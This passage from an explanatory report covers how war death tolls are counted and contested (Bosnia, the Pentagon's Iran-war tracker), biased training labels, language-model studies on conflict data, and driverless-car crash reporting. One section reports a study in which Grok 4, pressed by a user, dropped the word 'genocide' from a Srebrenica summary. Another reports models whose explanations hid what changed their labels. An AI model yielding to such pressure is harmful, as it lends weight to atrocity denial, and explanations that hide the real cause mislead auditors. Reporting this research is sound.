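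Ball and colleagues had also planned a capture-recapture estimate, but the records no longer showed how the original sources overlapped. The staff had apparently edited many matched records to make them agree, and 118,520 unapproved records had no link to any approved victim. The experts therefore called the total an approximate minimum.

This assessment was not fully independent. Norway's foreign ministry was the project's main funder, according to Dawn's *97,000 killed in Bosnian war*. Ewa Tabeau also worked for prosecutors at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), where she led a separate count.

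For that count, *Rat u Bosni i Hercegovini 1992.-1995* (Zwierzchowski and Tabeau, 2010) combined civil death registers, the records of three armies, lists of missing people, exhumation records and several other lists. It left out witness statements and press reports. Zwierzchowski and Tabeau checked names against the 1991 census and removed people who appeared on voter lists after the war, which left 89,186 documented deaths. Using capture-recapture, they estimated that every list had missed another 15,546 deaths (interval 14,092 to 17,494), for a total of 104,732. ICTY (2011) calls this its demographers' final estimate.

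The result depends heavily on a correction for failed matches between records with misspelled names or other errors. About 90 percent of the records matched someone in the census, so Zwierzchowski and Tabeau measured the overlap between lists for those records and assumed it was the same for the rest. Without this correction, the estimate would have been 167,426. The correction is reasonable, but it would make the estimate too low if people with faulty records were on fewer lists. The published interval doesn't account for that possibility.

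The two counts share some sources, including the Muslims Against Genocide list, so their agreement is not fully independent confirmation. Their definitions also differ slightly. The Sarajevo centre excluded accidents, while the tribunal's demographers included some falls, gas explosions and drownings during the sieges of Sarajevo and Mostar. Neither tried to count everyone who died because food or medicine ran out. Zwierzchowski and Tabeau rejected a higher 2008 estimate based on a survey about siblings. Still, neither a prosecutor's office nor a Bosniak researcher halving his own side's figure had much reason to understate the killing.

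### The objections to the lower figure

Tokača and his staff received death threats, and most of the criticism came from other Bosniaks. Smail Čekić, who headed a Sarajevo institute that studies war crimes, accused Tokača of obscuring the scale of the genocide, according to RFE/RL's *Bosnian Researcher Counts War Dead, And Faces Threats For His Methods*. Čekić wanted the statistics to include the children the dead would have had. A total that included them would use a different definition, so it couldn't show that the count of deaths is wrong.

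Izvor, an association in Prijedor that had given the centre its own data, objected that the list included living people. It named three, one of them the owner of a baking company. The criticism is serious, and checking the names against post-war voter lists might have caught such errors. But errors of this kind would make the total too high.

Nura Begović, of the group Women of Srebrenica, objected that Tokača could not portray men as soldiers when Serb forces had hunted them through the forests, tied them up and executed them. She added that nobody from the centre had visited the mothers to ask about their sons (Srebrenica Genocide Blog, *Feud Between Smail Cekic & Mirsad Tokaca*, 2009). In the database, "soldier" meant only that a person belonged to an armed force, so it included prisoners whom their captors had shot. A separate field was meant for the circumstances of death, but it was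 blank in 96 percent of the records.

Ball and colleagues also thought the database listed too few of the dead as civilians. Some families had applied for military benefits after a death or considered it an honour to bury a relative among the defenders, so some civilians were on army lists. As with Iran's martyrs, this changes the count in each category but not the total.

None of these objections provides evidence of another 100,000 killings. Tokača argued that a real number would not change the character of the war.

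### What to publish

The publisher of a count should release:

- the harm definition, with the date of any change and the old totals recalculated under the new rule
- a file for each case, with the original entry kept beside any correction, or a secure substitute
- low, best and high figures, as UCDP does, with the rule behind each
- the source of every label
- the funders, and what they, the labelers and the main sources stand to gain
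- a dated log of corrections

In the example of the ministry and the monitoring group, the low figure would be 605 and the high figure 635. If the panel thought half of the undecided cases were probably real, the best figure would be 620. Any estimate of unrecorded deaths should have its own line, because readers easily mistake a minimum for a total. According to the Humanitarian Law Center, the printed edition of the Bosnian list has a separate volume for nearly 5,000 people whose circumstances of death remain uncertain.

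Naming the source of each label lets readers recount without the sources they distrust. If the Bosnian database named them, a user could exclude every "soldier" label that came only from a list linked to benefits. Ball and colleagues couldn't do this with the copy they received, because it didn't identify the source for 39,316 of the 96,895 approved victims and gave only broad groups of sources for the rest. The staff in Sarajevo could trace each case.

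### Protecting victims and witnesses

Publishing complete case files would let anyone repeat the matching, but it could lead a government to a witness or a victim's family. Removing names is often not enough. If only one 14-year-old girl died in a village in a given month, the neighbours know who she was and may guess who reported her death. Publishing the district instead of the village, or the month instead of the day, protects people better but makes matching harder.

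If the full files can't be published, an auditor whom both sides trust can read them under a confidentiality agreement and publish the error rate. The auditor should choose the sample, which should be larger than the 50 cases used in Bosnia. If a sample of 1,000 records had contained the same 2 percent of duplicates, the estimated number of duplicates in the whole database would have ranged from about 1,100 to 2,800 instead of 0 to 5,700. Whoever made the count can also publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the sealed files that will no longer match if someone later alters a record.

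Casualty records can be useful without names. The War Horse, a news organisation, used a freedom of information request to obtain records of about 400 US casualties in the Iran war. They list each person's branch, rank, and type and date of injury. Each record covers one incident, so a soldier wounded twice appears twice.

When witnesses still live under the control of the people they accuse, their safety should come before letting outsiders check the files. Whoever publishes the count should then say that nobody independent has seen the files, and readers should give the count less weight. Relatives also need a way to have a name withheld or a label reviewed.

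### The Pentagon's changing count

The Defense Casualty Analysis System is the Pentagon's official database of US troops killed and wounded. Its figures for the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, changed several times, and reporters had to track the changes by watching the website.

| Date in 2026 | Deaths listed | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | 18 | Includes four soldiers who died after fighting resumed in July |
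| 22–23 July | 14 | The four deaths disappear, and the number of wounded falls from 482 to 420 |
| 25–26 July | 18 | The four deaths return in a new category |
| About 23 September | 19 | One death added |
| 9–10 October | 21 | Two earlier deaths added, one of them from March |
| 28–29 October | 23 | Two airmen added, neither killed by enemy fire |

Pentagon spokesmen blamed the July drop on "temporary data disruptions" and denied hiding the toll (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. troops killed recently were moved from the Iran war death toll*). There were real glitches, and CNN saw the totals fluctuate from minute to minute (Winkie, *Iran war casualty count eclipses 600 as Pentagon quietly changes accounting*). But sources told the New York Times that the administration had decided to remove the deaths (NOTUS, *The Pentagon Faces Questions After Casualties Disappeared From Public Tracker*).

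A glitch also doesn't explain why the four deaths reappeared in a different category. The Pentagon put them under "Overseas Operations", which starts on 7 July, and left the toll for Operation Epic Fury, its name for the original campaign, at 14. In a letter to the defence secretary, Meeks (2026), a member of Congress, demanded that the Pentagon return the four names to the Epic Fury count.

President Trump had told Congress that a new conflict with Iran began on 7 July. US law gives a president 60 days to end military operations that Congress hasn't authorised, so the administration may have had a stake in separating the two phases of the war. Officials may also have sincerely regarded the July fighting as a new operation, but they should have said so when they moved the records.

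The March death was Major Sorffly Davius, who died in Kuwait after a medical incident. The Pentagon announced his death at the time but attributed it to another operation. Turse (2026) reports in *Pentagon Finally Counts an Iran War Death* that it added him to the Iran total only after The Intercept had raised his case for more than six months. In July, Senator Kelly's office (2026) had released a letter asking whether the count left out troops in the region serving under another operation's name.

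An unnamed defence official said the department was trying to include all troop deaths in the region, not just those from combat, according to Associated Press' *Pentagon raises official U.S. death toll during the Iran war* (2026). That definition is sensible, but it doesn't fully explain the earlier omission. The old total already included six airmen killed in a refuelling tanker crash in March, and the Pentagon also classes those deaths as nonhostile.

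A log entry for Davius could have been short: "9 October. Death of 6 March added, previously under another operation. Reason: count now covers all deaths in the region." Every entry should also give the old and new totals and name the office that approved the change. Readers could then have seen that the October rise from 19 to 21 came from adding earlier deaths, and they could have told whether the July drop was a fault or a decision.

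### When to leave two figures standing

According to Frank (2026), in *Iran war US military death toll rises to 23*, enemy fire killed 11 of the 23 US troops who died in the Iran war, and the Pentagon classes the other 12 deaths as nonhostile. The right figure is 11 for how many troops Iran killed and 23 for how many died in the wider operation, so averaging them to 17 would give the wrong answer to both questions.

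A report should also give both figures when a party won't open its files, when a panel can't decide, or when the two estimates depend on untestable assumptions. For El Fasher, the average of the UN's 6,000 and Yale's 60,000 would be 33,000, which neither source's evidence supports. For Bosnia, the 97,207 recorded victims and the estimate of 104,732 are more informative side by side than as an average of about 101,000.

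Averaging also rewards exaggeration. If the monitoring group knew that a mediator would average the two counts, every 100 deaths it invented would raise the result by 50.

Averaging two estimates makes sense when they measure the same thing, their errors are independent and neither is biased in a known direction. Each estimate's weight should then be proportional to 1 divided by its variance. If one survey gives 80,000 deaths with a standard error of 6,000 and another gives 70,000 with a standard error of 3,000, the second gets four times the weight, and the combined estimate is 72,000. Counts from opposing sides in a war seldom meet these conditions, because each side's stake in the number probably biases its count in one direction.

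## Training models on labels from interested parties

Someone who reads two armies' counts can allow for each army's stake in the number, but a model trained on the labels behind those counts learns to reproduce them regardless of who assigned them. The harm this does depends less on how many labels are wrong than on which ones are wrong.

### Random errors and interested errors

Suppose a dataset contains short written descriptions of 500 attacks by an army on civilians and 500 battles between the army and rebels. A developer trains a model to tell the two apart, but a fifth of the labels are wrong.

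If the errors are random, every label has the same 20 percent chance of being wrong. Let p be the true probability that an event with a certain description was an attack. The share of such events labeled "attack" is then

0.8 × p + 0.2 × (1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6p

This is above one half exactly when p is above one half, so the more common label for each kind of description is still the right one. With enough examples, a model can learn the true rule. It will score only about 80 percent on equally noisy test labels, because a fifth of its correct answers will be marked wrong.

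Suppose that the army is the only source for 200 of the 500 attacks, and that it describes them as clashes with terrorists. The coders therefore label all 200 "battle", and the model can learn to associate the style of army statements with that label. If the test labels come from the same sources, the model can score 100 percent while missing 40 percent of the attacks.

| Cause of the wrong labels | Wrong labels | Model's score on similar test labels | Model's true accuracy |
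|---|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 20% | 80% | 100% |
| Army statements | 20% | 100% | 80% |

More data helps with the random mistakes but not with the army's, because the army's are concentrated in a group of events that the model can recognise, and most of the labels in that group are wrong. Errors that all go in one direction do less damage when they are spread at random. If coders mislabeled a random 40 percent of the attacks and none of the battles, 60 percent of the labels on any clear description of an attack would still be right, and the model would still learn to call such events attacks.

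Random labeling errors still inflate a count of rare harms. If only 5 percent of events were attacks, adding up the model's probabilities would put the share at 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 23 percent, even if its yes-or-no answers were all correct.

Methods for cleaning up bad labels often assume that the errors are random. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) attribute this assumption to a poor understanding of what really causes labeling errors. They instead borrow a model from survey research and psychology. In its basic form, the model splits the error in a label into parts due to the difficulty of the case, the labeler's lasting tendencies, and passing conditions such as tiredness. Error caused by a labeler's stake doesn't fit neatly into any of these. An army spokesman may be accurate about most events and wrong only about those in which the army killed civilians,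 so the error depends on the labeler and the case together.

### Six models and ACLED's labels

Muki and Owolabi (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, tested how well language models reproduce ACLED's labels. They used 1,000 events from Nigeria and 1,000 from Cameroon, dated 2020 to 2024, with state forces involved in half of each set. The models had to use ACLED's own notes to sort each event into one of its six types: violence against civilians, battles, explosions, protests, riots and strategic developments. ACLED's labels served as the ground truth.

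Gemma, Llama, Mistral and OLMo are general-purpose models with three to seven billion parameters, very small by current standards. Muki and Owolabi trained the other two models, AfroConfliBERT and AfroConfliLLAMA, on 81,104 African events from ACLED. The last two columns cover Cameroon, where ACLED recorded 362 attacks on civilians and 339 battles in the test set.

| Model | Accuracy, Nigeria | Accuracy, Cameroon | Attacks labeled "battle" | Battles labeled as attacks |
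|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0 | 62 |
| Llama | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0 | 35 |
| Mistral | 0.79 | 0.70 | 6 | 16 |
| OLMo | 0.76 | 0.66 | 6 | 14 |
| AfroConfliBERT | 0.97 | 0.94 | 1 | 2 |
| AfroConfliLLAMA | 0.97 | 0.96 | 3 | 1 |

The general models rarely labeled an attack on civilians as a battle, but they often labeled battles as attacks on civilians. Gemma's 62 errors of the second kind would alone raise the count of attacks on civilians in Cameroon by 17 percent. The two models trained on ACLED's data made very few errors of either kind.

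Accuracy can hide errors that favour one side, so Muki and Owolabi also compared events involving state forces with events involving other armed groups. The next table gives the differences for the label "violence against civilians", in percentage points. A negative number in a sensitivity column means that the model missed a larger share of attacks by state forces than of attacks by other groups. A negative number in a false-alarm column means that the model wrongly applied the label to events involving state forces less often. An asterisk marks a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance, although about one of the 24 comparisons would get an asterisk by chance.

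| Model | Sensitivity, Nigeria | False alarms, Nigeria | Sensitivity, Cameroon | False alarms, Cameroon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | −1.2 | +2.6 | −0.7 | +2.9 |
| Llama | 0.0 | −17.7* | −3.3* | −4.8 |
| Mistral | −22.5* | −5.3* | +2.9 | −14.5* |
| OLMo | −12.5* | −7.3* | +8.9* | −8.3* |
| AfroConfliBERT | −4.0 | −0.6 | −1.0 | +8.4* |
| AfroConfliLLAMA | −6.6* | −0.8 | −3.8 | +1.3 |

Most of the marked differences favour the state. The largest is Mistral's, at 22.5 points. A monitor that relied on Mistral in Nigeria would undercount attacks by soldiers and police in particular. But in Cameroon, OLMo was better at detecting attacks by state forces, and AfroConfliBERT wrongly flagged those forces more often.

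Muki and Owolabi give more weight to another measure, the difference in how often a model applies the label. In Nigeria, the two trained models labeled events with state forces as violence against civilians about 31 percentage points less often than events with other groups. (The paper's abstract gives 36.5 percent, which doesn't match its results for these models.) Muki and Owolabi treat this gap as bias, but a model that labeled every event correctly would also have a gap if soldiers attacked civilians in a smaller share of their recorded events than insurgents did.

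AfroConfliBERT's labels differed from ACLED's on only 28 of the 1,000 Nigerian events. With 500 events in each group, those 28 errors could account for at most 5.6 points of the gap. The other 25 points must already be in ACLED's labels. Those labels may be accurate, since Boko Haram and other armed groups in Nigeria have killed a great many civilians. Part of the gap could also come from sources that describe soldiers' attacks on villagers as battles.

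This test cannot distinguish between those explanations, because it measures only agreement with ACLED. A model would lose points for correctly classifying an event that ACLED had mislabeled because of a false army statement. ACLED's notes make the problem worse, since a coder who has decided an event was a battle will probably describe it as one.

Muki and Owolabi call ACLED the gold standard and cite an article that ACLED's founder co-wrote. Öberg (2025), who directs the rival UCDP, argued in reply to that article that a dataset's validity depends on what it is meant to measure. Öberg and ACLED's founder each have a stake in their own dataset's reputation, but Öberg's point is correct. Agreement with ACLED shows that a model has learned ACLED's definitions, which is useful to someone who wants more data of the same kind.

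### How wording changes a label

Parties to a war write many of the statements that coders and models work from, so Muki and Owolabi also tested whether loaded words change a model's label. They added phrases to descriptions of clear-cut events without changing what had happened. In Nigeria, "unprovoked" changed the label in 21 percent of 114 trials and "using excessive force" in 19 percent. Neutral edits, such as replacing "said" with "stated", changed it in 4 percent. In the paper's most striking result, "violating human rights" changed 67 percent of labels in Cameroon, but there were only six trials, so the true rate could be anywhere from 22 to 96 percent.

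In Nigeria, condemning phrases changed 34 percent of OLMo's labels and 26 percent of Mistral's, the two highest rates among the models. The general models' explanations for changed labels seldom mentioned the added words (18 percent of the time for Llama and 8 percent for Mistral), so an auditor who relied on those explanations would usually miss the cause. Giving the models more labeled examples didn't reliably help. In Cameroon, going from three examples to five removed Llama's tendency to label battles as attacks but made OLMo's much worse.

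The models trained on ACLED's data were much steadier, and AfroConfliBERT's labels in Cameroon never changed. This may be partly because it relies on formatting. Muki and Owolabi examined which part of the text most influenced AfroConfliBERT's label for 20 events. It was a verb such as "killed" or "ambushed" in 12 events and a punctuation mark in the other eight. A model that relies on formatting will ignore loaded adjectives, but it could also learn to recognise the format of an army press release.

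The general models' error rates are weak evidence about the best current models, which are far larger. But the problem with the ground truth affects models of any size, and a more capable model should be better at learning the habits of a particular source.

### Forecasting what a dataset will record

A conflict-forecasting model predicts what its chosen dataset will record. *From Newswire to Nexus* (2025) describes how coders at UCDP or ACLED label events, mostly from news agency reports by Reuters, Agence France-Presse, China's state-run Xinhua and others, and how forecasters then build models on those labels. It also examines whether a model could forecast directly from the news text. That would remove the coders' judgments from the model's input, but developers would still need recorded outcomes to test it, and the news reports would still depend on interested sources.

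Forecasters predict different quantities depending on the dataset they use. VIEWS, an academic forecasting project, invited research teams to predict the number of deaths that UCDP would report. The system in ACLED's *CAST methodology* forecasts how many battles, explosions and attacks on civilians will occur in each province over the next six four-week periods. Each attack counts as one event, whether it kills one person or a hundred. Mislabeling an attack as a battle wouldn't change the system's overall total, but it would change the forecast for each type.

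The targets can diverge widely, as they do for Mexico. For 2021, ACLED recorded 6,739 civilian deaths there, more than 81 percent of its total for the country, so that total was at most about 8,300. UCDP recorded only 28 civilian deaths but roughly 18,000 to 19,000 violent deaths overall. Models trained on these datasets could each forecast their own dataset well and still give very different predictions for Mexico. The one trained on ACLED's figures would predict extreme danger for civilians, while the one trained on UCDP's would predict almost no civilian deaths but more than twice as many deaths in total.

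Whether a forecast counts as a success also depends on the dataset used to score it. A forecast of 20,000 deaths in Sudan for 2025 would have been almost exactly right by ACLED's count and 50,000 too low by UCDP's.

*A review and comparison of conflict early warning systems* (Rød, Gåsste and Hegre, 2024) found that the systems vary considerably in their key parameters but overlap significantly in the countries they place at highest risk. For a government that only wants to know where to look first, the choice of dataset may therefore matter less than the Mexican figures suggest. It matters more to an aid agency that must decide how much food or medicine to send.

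Nemkova, Lingareddy and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?*, show how a single ground truth can make a forecaster look better than it is. They asked GPT-4 and Llama 2, both now long outdated, to forecast the next month's violence in countries including Sudan, Israel and Iran, and scored the answers against ACLED's death counts. Using only what it had learned in training, GPT-4 chose the right category for Sudan in 75 percent of months, but its other scores there are exactly what a model would get by giving the same answer every month.

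GPT-4's predictions were more accurate for some countries when it also received news summaries and ACLED's death counts for the previous twelve weeks. For Israel, its average error fell from 218 deaths a month to 94. The extra information helped it predict ACLED's next figure, but the error would have fallen in the same way if ACLED's sources had hidden the same kinds of deaths throughout.

Forecasters can allow for some errors in the data, and Vesco and colleagues expect their model of UCDP's undercounting to make forecasts more accurate. But its correction depends on the number of deaths and the type of violence that UCDP records, not on who reported them. Ten recorded deaths in a battle get the same adjustment whether the figure came from an army or a hospital, so the correction can't remove bias that arises because one side has a stake in the number. Many forecasts also don't show how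 uncertain the death toll is. According to *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025), existing systems generally give either the probability of conflict or a single number of deaths.

### Asking a chatbot how many people died

Many people who will never train a classifier now ask chatbots about wars. A chatbot's answer depends on the texts in its training data, and each side in a war writes many texts of its own.

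The best-known test of this is now dated. In *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025) asked GPT-3.5 about 50 Israeli airstrikes on Palestinians in Hebrew and Arabic, and about 50 Turkish airstrikes on Kurds in Turkish and Kurdish. They put each question 50 times in each language. On average, the death tolls were 34 percent (±11 points) lower in Hebrew than in Arabic and 33 percent (±12 points) lower in Turkish than in Kurdish. The model was also more likely to deny that a strike had happened, or to describe another event, when the question was in the attacker's language. Counting those answers as zero deaths widens the gap to more than 50 percent. A small repeat with GPT-4, using ten strikes from each conflict, found differences in the same direction.

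Steinert and Kazenwadel checked the Israeli strikes against Arabic news reports from the days after each one. The reports closely matched UCDP's figures, while GPT-3.5's figures were too high in both Hebrew and Arabic. The gap between the languages therefore doesn't show that the Hebrew answers repeated Israeli propaganda and the Arabic ones were true. The model had apparently mixed up these strikes with deadlier, more famous ones, or given running totals for a whole war. The lower Hebrew figures were closer to the recorded tolls on average, though probably for the wrong reason.

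Missing death tolls were also a problem. Steinert and Kazenwadel found a Turkish news report with a death toll for only one of the 50 Turkish strikes. When asked in Turkish about strikes on Kurds, the model often described 13 Turkish captives whom Kurdish militants had killed in a cave. A government can therefore influence a model by keeping a death toll out of the news, even if no false numbers enter the training data.

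Newer models still give different answers in different languages, at least on questions of blame. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, asked GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash to rate ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements about the war in Ukraine. He did this in 112 languages, with ten repetitions. The models leaned towards Ukraine in every language, but by very different amounts. On a scale from −100 (full agreement with the Ukrainian side) to 100 (full agreement with the Russian side), the average was −70 in Ukrainian, −54 in Swedish, −45 in Russian and −43 in Mandarin.

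Countries whose languages produced more pro-Russian answers also tended to have more favourable public views of Russia (a correlation of 0.57) and to give less aid to Ukraine (0.71). Chupilkin suggests that wartime propaganda may have entered the training data, but he didn't trace any. He cites work by Hannah Waight and colleagues, who found material from Chinese state-coordinated media in training datasets and showed that further training on it can change a model's answers. A model's weak grasp of some languages could explain part of the pattern. The most pro-Russian score, −27, came in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic with little written text, where a model may give less decided answers. Weak language skills can't explain the scores for Russian and Mandarin. None of the statements required a model to give a death toll, so the study doesn't show whether newer models still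 give casualty figures that vary by language.

Many chatbots now search for sources before they answer, which should help with obscure airstrikes, but they then have to handle sources that disagree. Östling and Kurfalı (2026), in *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, hid two contradictory statements in news articles, often in different languages, and asked 12 models about them. One article might name John Delcroft as a band's original singer, and another might name John Ashwren. When the articles totaled about 25,000 words, GPT-5.2 gave both names in 13 of 2,400 answers and only one name in 2,385.

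Östling and Kurfalı told the models to answer with only the full name, which discouraged them from mentioning a conflict. Even without that instruction, the models left most contradictions unmentioned. They tended to ignore statements in Russian and to favor statements in the language of the question. Östling and Kurfalı also describe earlier research in which models chose a claim repeated by unreliable sources over one from a credible source. If models treat death tolls the same way, a reader would see one number where UCDP gives a low, a best and a high figure, and a party could promote its own number by repeating it. Asking directly for contradictions helps, and in another study they cite, the best models found about 60 percent of them when asked.

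Users can also push a model towards one side's label. Kryshtal (2026), in *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?*, tested nine configurations of six models in 90 conversations each about conflicts such as those in Myanmar, Ukraine and the Balkans. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the answers for failures such as treating the denial of a genocide as a legitimate view. Overall failure rates ranged from 6 percent for GPT-5.4-mini to 47 percent for Grok 4. When the user pressed for "balance" about documented atrocities, five of the nine configurations failed in 80 to 100 percent of conversations. In one conversation, a user said that Serbian partners objected to the word "genocide" in the title of a summary about Srebrenica. Grok 4 removed the word and presented it as one interpretation among several, although two international courts had ruled that the killings were genocide.

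Each of those failure rates under pressure comes from only 15 conversations per configuration. Claude Sonnet 4 did the grading and was also one of the models tested, although it didn't come first. The reported agreement of 0.81 is between five runs of the same grader, so it measures consistency rather than accuracy. Two peacebuilding practitioners scored a sample of conversations blind, and Kryshtal used their scores to adjust the grading rules. Most of the models tested are now several generations old.

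Asking for both sides is sometimes reasonable. A chatbot that gives only one death toll for El Fasher misleads the reader, because the evidence is divided. But courts have ruled that the Srebrenica massacre was genocide, and reopening that question helps only those who want to deny it.

### Recording sources and keeping disagreement

The easiest remedy is to store the source of every label, which the publisher of a count should do anyway. In the example of the army's 200 hidden attacks, this would show that no event known only from the army is labeled "attack". The army might have reported its battles and left the attacks to others, so the pattern alone wouldn't prove that it hid any. But the developer could report the model's accuracy separately for each source, or train it without the army's events and see which answers change. UCDP's data already include the source article for each event,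 and Steinert and Kazenwadel used that field to find the airstrikes they studied.

The army still influences the descriptions after its labels are removed. If an army statement reports only that ten terrorists died in a clash, neither a person nor a model can tell from the text that the dead were farmers. The most useful answer is then "unknown", which a model can only learn to give if the dataset includes it as a label.

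Developers can also keep every labeler's answer instead of only the majority's. If two of five labelers call an event an attack and the rest call it a battle, the model learns to predict 40 percent for "attack" instead of just "battle". This suits questions such as how offensive an image is, where annotators' backgrounds affect their answers and there may be no single truth. Chew and colleagues offer a way to test whether a task's labels behave as if there were one shared truth or several individual ones. Whether soldiers shot unarmed people has one answer, which the percentage of labelers who say yes doesn't establish. Keeping the disagreement shows readers that somebody objected, but the percentage still favors the side that supplies more labelers.

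### Estimating each labeler's error rates

In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating labelers' error rates when nobody knows any of the true labels. It works by going back and forth between the cases and the labelers:

1. Guess the probability that each case is a harm, for example from the share of labelers who say so.
2. Treat these guesses as correct, and use them to calculate the prevalence and each labeler's sensitivity and specificity.
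3. Use those rates to calculate a new probability for each case.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 uses Bayes' rule:

probability of harm = π × H / (π × H + (1 − π) × N)

Here π is the prevalence. H is the chance of seeing this set of labels if the case is a harm. It is the product of sensitivity for each labeler who said "harm" and 1 − sensitivity for each who didn't. N is the chance of the same labels if the case is not a harm. It is the product of 1 − specificity for each labeler who said "harm" and specificity for each who didn't.

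Suppose half of all cases are harms, and three labelers are right 90, 80 and 60 percent of the time, whether or not a case is a harm. If only the most accurate labeler says "harm", the probability of getting these three labels is H = 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.072 if the case is a harm and N = 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.048 if it isn't. The probability of harm is then 0.072 / 0.120, or 60 percent. A majority vote would label the case "not harm", but this method gives the most accurate labeler more weight than the other two combined.

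Multiplying the rates assumes that labelers make their mistakes independently, which is false when they share a stake. Suppose five people label the 1,000 events from the first example. Three side with the army and label its 200 hidden attacks as battles. The other two have their own evidence and label every event correctly. All five agree on the remaining 800.

Two of the five labelers call the disputed events attacks, so the starting guess for each is 40 percent. In step 2, the army's three supporters then appear to miss 21 percent of attacks, and the two correct labelers appear to raise false alarms on 19 percent of battles. Three independent misses have a probability of 0.21³, or about 1 percent, while two independent false alarms have a probability of 0.19², or almost 4 percent. The method therefore decides that the two are more likely to be wrong. After one round, the probability that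 a disputed event was an attack is down to 13 percent, and after two rounds it is 0.4 percent. The final estimates are badly wrong:

| | Truth | Dawid–Skene estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of events that were attacks | 50% | 30% |
| Sensitivity of the army's three supporters | 60% | 100% |
| Specificity of the two correct labelers | 100% | 71% |

A developer who used these estimates to remove unreliable labelers would dismiss the only two who were right. If two labelers supported the army and three didn't, the same procedure would reach the correct answer. With a stake this strong, the method works much like a majority vote, although its output looks like a measurement of each person's reliability.

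### Checking the estimates with a small independent sample

Checking some events against outside evidence would expose the mistake. Suppose an auditor picks 100 of the 1,000 events at random and sends investigators to the sites, as Khan and Gopal did in Iraq. They should find about 50 attacks, of which the army's supporters labeled about 20 as battles. That puts the supporters' sensitivity at 60 percent, with a margin of error of about 14 points, so the estimate of 100 percent can't be right. A model trained on the majority's labels would score about 80 percent on this sample, down from 100 percent on the old test. Even a random sample of 20 events would have a 99 percent chance of including at least one mislabeled attack.

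Checking only the events that labelers disagree about would take less effort and would work here, but it would find nothing if all five labelers supported the army.

The developer also has to use the checked events correctly, because adding them to the Dawid–Skene procedure with their true labels fixed may not correct the labels of the unchecked events. With 20 of the 200 disputed events fixed as attacks, the procedure still labels the other 180 as battles, because it treats the 20 as occasional errors by three otherwise accurate labelers.

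It is better to calculate the error rates from the sample alone and then apply step 3 once. Suppose that in the sample, the army's supporters each miss 40 percent of attacks and never label a battle as an attack, while the other two labelers never miss an attack but each label 2 percent of battles as attacks. If half of all events are attacks, the probability that a disputed event was an attack is 0.4³ / (0.4³ + 0.02²), or more than 99 percent.

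A random sample of 100 events may be too small to reveal mislabeling that affects only a few of them. If a militia carried out 1 percent of the attacks and its allies mislabeled them all, the sample could easily contain none. An auditor who has mapped the parties' stakes beforehand can draw extra events from the groups where someone had a reason to mislabel them, then give those events less weight when estimating the overall error rate.

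## Counting crashes of driverless cars

In the United States, the companies that run driverless cars write the federal records of their own crashes, including what the car hit, whether the automation was on and whether anyone was hurt. A low total helps them win passengers, permits and investors, so they have a clear stake in the count, as an air force does when it counts the civilians it has killed. Outsiders can still check part of the count, because police forces and insurers keep records too.

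### The federal reporting order

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, has required crash reports on automated vehicles since 2021. Its current rules, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and apply to the manufacturers and operators named in the order. They cover automated driving systems, such as Waymo's, which do all the driving, though usually only in certain places or conditions. They also cover driver assistance systems, such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which steer and control the speed while a human driver has to stay alert.

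A crash means any physical impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. The rules apply if the automation was on at any time from 30 seconds before the impact, so a company can't leave out crashes in which a human took over at the last moment. The company has five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag or involves hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the same deadline applies if any vehicle needed towing. The company must report less serious crashes of these systems monthly if it expects the damage to exceed $1,000, or if its own car hit something or was the only vehicle involved.

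Before June 2025, companies had to report almost any contact. Now, if another car bumps a stationary robotaxi and does little damage, the crash usually stays out of the data. A fall in reports after that month therefore doesn't show that the cars improved. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that reports of such minor collisions are less likely to help the agency find defects. In May 2026, NHTSA decided to keep the reporting order as it is. The order runs until April 2028, and NHTSA plans to write the requirements into a regulation.

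Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold three items: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written narrative of the crash. The narrative matters most because it is often the best evidence of who hit whom. A company that fails to report, or reports untruthfully, risks a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

The order doesn't require companies to report how many cars they run or how far the cars drive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. NHTSA uses the reports to spot defects, which a single crash can reveal whatever the mileage. The raw totals can also make a company look worse for keeping better records. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, a manufacturer whose cars transmit crash data may report more crashes than one that has to wait for customers to complain. The Alliance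 for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, has rightly argued that the data are of limited use without miles travelled, but robotaxi companies know their own mileage, and only Waymo publishes enough of it to calculate a rate.

### Fourteen crashes in Austin

Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in late June 2025. In early 2026, EVXL's *Tesla's Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* reported 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, or one per 57,000 miles. The article first attributes both the crash count and the mileage to Tesla's filings but later says that the news site Electrek extrapolated the mileage from Tesla's quarterly results. If the cars had driven twice as far, the crash rate would be half as high.

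EVXL compared this rate with three benchmarks for human drivers. The table adds a fourth, for Austin, calculated from *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund.

| Human benchmark | Crashes it includes | Expected in 800,000 miles | Tesla's 14 crashes, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
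| One per 500,000 miles | Police-reported, US average | 1.6 | 8.8 |
| One per 287,000 miles | Police-reported, Austin area in 2024, without freeways | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| One per 229,000 miles | Tesla drivers' collisions, including minor ones | 3.5 | 4.0 |
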